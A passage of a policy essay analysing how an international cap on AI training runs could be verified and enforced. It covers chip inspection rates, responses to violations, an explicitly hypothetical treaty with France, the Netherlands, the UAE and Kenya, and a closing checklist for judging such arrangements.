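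Suppose the gain of 14 consists of 4 from having a frontier model and 10 from a ten-month head start, at 1 per month. If the parties notice the project after two months and can cancel its advantage two months later, the head start lasts only four months. The gain falls to 8, so the original offer, worth 10, is enough again.

The calculation depends on the response as much as on detection. If the parties argued for eight months about what to do, the outsider would keep its whole head start. Aarne and Petrie mostly discuss detection, assuming that retaliation can deter any detectable breach. That is a large assumption when the offender is a major power or the retaliation would also hurt those carrying it out.

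The most believable response to a violation may be for the other parties to resume their own training, since each would want to do so anyway. This would cancel the violator's head start but also restart the race, so the parties should have milder measures ready, such as stopping chip deliveries to the violator and cutting off its access to rented data centres.

Training takes time, which gives inspectors a chance to stop a run before it finishes. At the speed used in the earlier smuggling example, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about four months for a run of 10²⁷ operations. Stopping the run after two months would deny the developer most of what it wanted. Once the run is finished, somebody can copy the model to another country in hours, and no later penalty will undo that. Newer chips or better methods would shorten the time available, so the parties would have to keep revising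 their deadlines.

Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of detection: inspectors in chip factories, a registry of chips and data centres, and intelligence agencies looking for secret projects. They also suggest thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of them. The chance would be above 99 per cent with 5,000 altered devices and below 10 per cent with 100.

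Random testing is much better at exposing preparations for a huge training run than at exposing a small theft, because a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model. Detection is weaker still against an outsider that has accepted no inspection.

False alarms limit how automatic the response can be. If monthly checks of 200 data centres wrongly raised suspicion in 1 per cent of cases, there would be two false alarms a month. The parties could give the operator 48 hours to admit inspectors, suspend deliveries to that site if it refused, and move to wider penalties only if it still refused. The first two steps should start without a vote, because a vote would give the suspect's allies time to delay them.

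### A hypothetical agreement with four outsiders

No government has proposed the following design, and its dates and numbers are illustrative. In this example, the United States and China cap training runs at 10²⁷ operations on 1 January 2028. France represents a near-rival, the Netherlands a supplier of chipmaking equipment, the United Arab Emirates a data-centre host, and Kenya a state that mainly bears the effects. Suppose no developer in these four countries has come close to the cap.

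Each of the four states promises not to carry out, host or supply a training run above the threshold. In return, the parties show them any proposed change to the threshold 30 days before adopting it and answer their objections in writing. A state that wants to leave gives six months' notice. The rest of the offer differs from country to country.

| Outsider | Offer | Penalty for breaking the promise | Review | Sign of impending failure |
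|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (near-rival) | Use of the parties' best models, with six months' warning of any cut-off | No new chips or rented computing power from either party | 1 July 2028, then every six months, and whenever a French run reaches a quarter of the cap | It buys more chips or electricity than its declared projects need |
| Netherlands (supplier) | Guaranteed orders for its machines and a say in drafting the export rules | Loss of those orders and of American components | 1 January 2029, then yearly, and when another country sells a comparable machine | Its manufacturer accepts customers who will not name the factory |
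| United Arab Emirates (host) | Chips in quarterly instalments and long leases from American and Chinese companies | Deliveries and technical support stop, and the tenants leave | 1 April 2028, then every three months | Chips go missing, or a large tenant refuses to identify itself |
| Kenya (affected state) | Warning of incidents within 72 hours, compensation for damage and cheaper use of models | Loss of the lower prices, but not of the warnings | 1 January 2030, then every two years, and after any serious incident | It learns of an incident from the press or campaigns for a rival agreement |

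France should get its offer first, while it would still accept little in return for its promise. Suppose it would gain only 8 by going alone in 2028. The parties would do better to start with an offer worth 14 and keep the terms fixed. If they offered 8 and promised more as its laboratories improved, they would reward France for becoming more dangerous. The fixed offer would give France more than necessary at first, but the excess would serve as insurance.

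The Dutch penalty is weaker than it looks. The United States could stop production of ASML's machines because it makes important parts of them, but doing so would also deprive its own chipmakers of those machines. China, which cannot buy the most advanced machines today, could cause more trouble before the agreement began by demanding them in return for accepting a cap. Washington would probably refuse. If the two could not settle this, the design would fail whatever the Netherlands was offered.

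The Emirates need the most frequent reviews because a large data centre can be built in about four months. Quarterly deliveries would make the penalty credible, since the parties could stop the next shipment without breaking a long contract. The parties would have to keep shipping on time while the Emirates complied, because one unexplained delay could lower the Emirates' confidence and lead them to switch to another supplier.

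Threatening Kenya would achieve little, because it cannot break the cap. But Malaysia's campaign over Antarctica shows that a state without leverage can still challenge the legitimacy of an agreement made by others. The parties should keep sending Kenya warnings even if it leaves the agreement, because withholding them would endanger Kenyans without making anyone else safer.

Suppose that by 2030 free models have reduced the value of France's access from 7 to 4, and a new French government has lowered its estimate of the danger spared from 3 to 1. With confidence at 0.9, a voice worth 1 and an expected penalty of 3.7, cooperation is now worth 9.3 to France, while the gain from going alone has risen to 12. Although France is still keeping its promise, the next review should treat the agreement as close to failure.

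The parties could offer France a vote on the cap in exchange for full inspection. If France valued the vote at 1.5 more than its present voice, cooperation would be worth 10.8 to it. They could also raise the cap slightly. If this reduced the gain from going alone to 10.5 and left France's other estimates unchanged, the arrangement would hold again, though narrowly.

A higher cap would be the wrong concession if new evidence showed that models just above the present cap were dangerous. The parties would then have to show France the evidence, give it better access and rely more on the penalty. If this failed, France would give notice, and the parties would have six months to negotiate or prepare for its departure. Giving France a vote would also encourage the Netherlands to ask for one, as Pakistan asked for the nuclear exemption India had received. The parties should therefore publish the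 conditions for a vote in 2028, before anyone needs one.

### A checklist for judging an arrangement

- Which outsiders could break the agreement alone, and which pairs of suppliers and hosts could do it together?
- Does each of these outsiders still do better by cooperating if its gain from going alone rises by 40 per cent?
- Can the parties withhold what they offer from a state that breaks its promise, and what stops them from withholding it from one that does not?
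- Would the parties carry out the penalty if the threat failed, given what it would cost them?
- Did outsiders see the plan while the parties could still change it?
- Can a new member qualify by a published test, and can one hostile government keep it out anyway?
- Can the parties detect a forbidden training run and respond before it finishes?
- What chips, models and knowledge would a departing state keep?
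- When is the next review, and which event would bring it forward?
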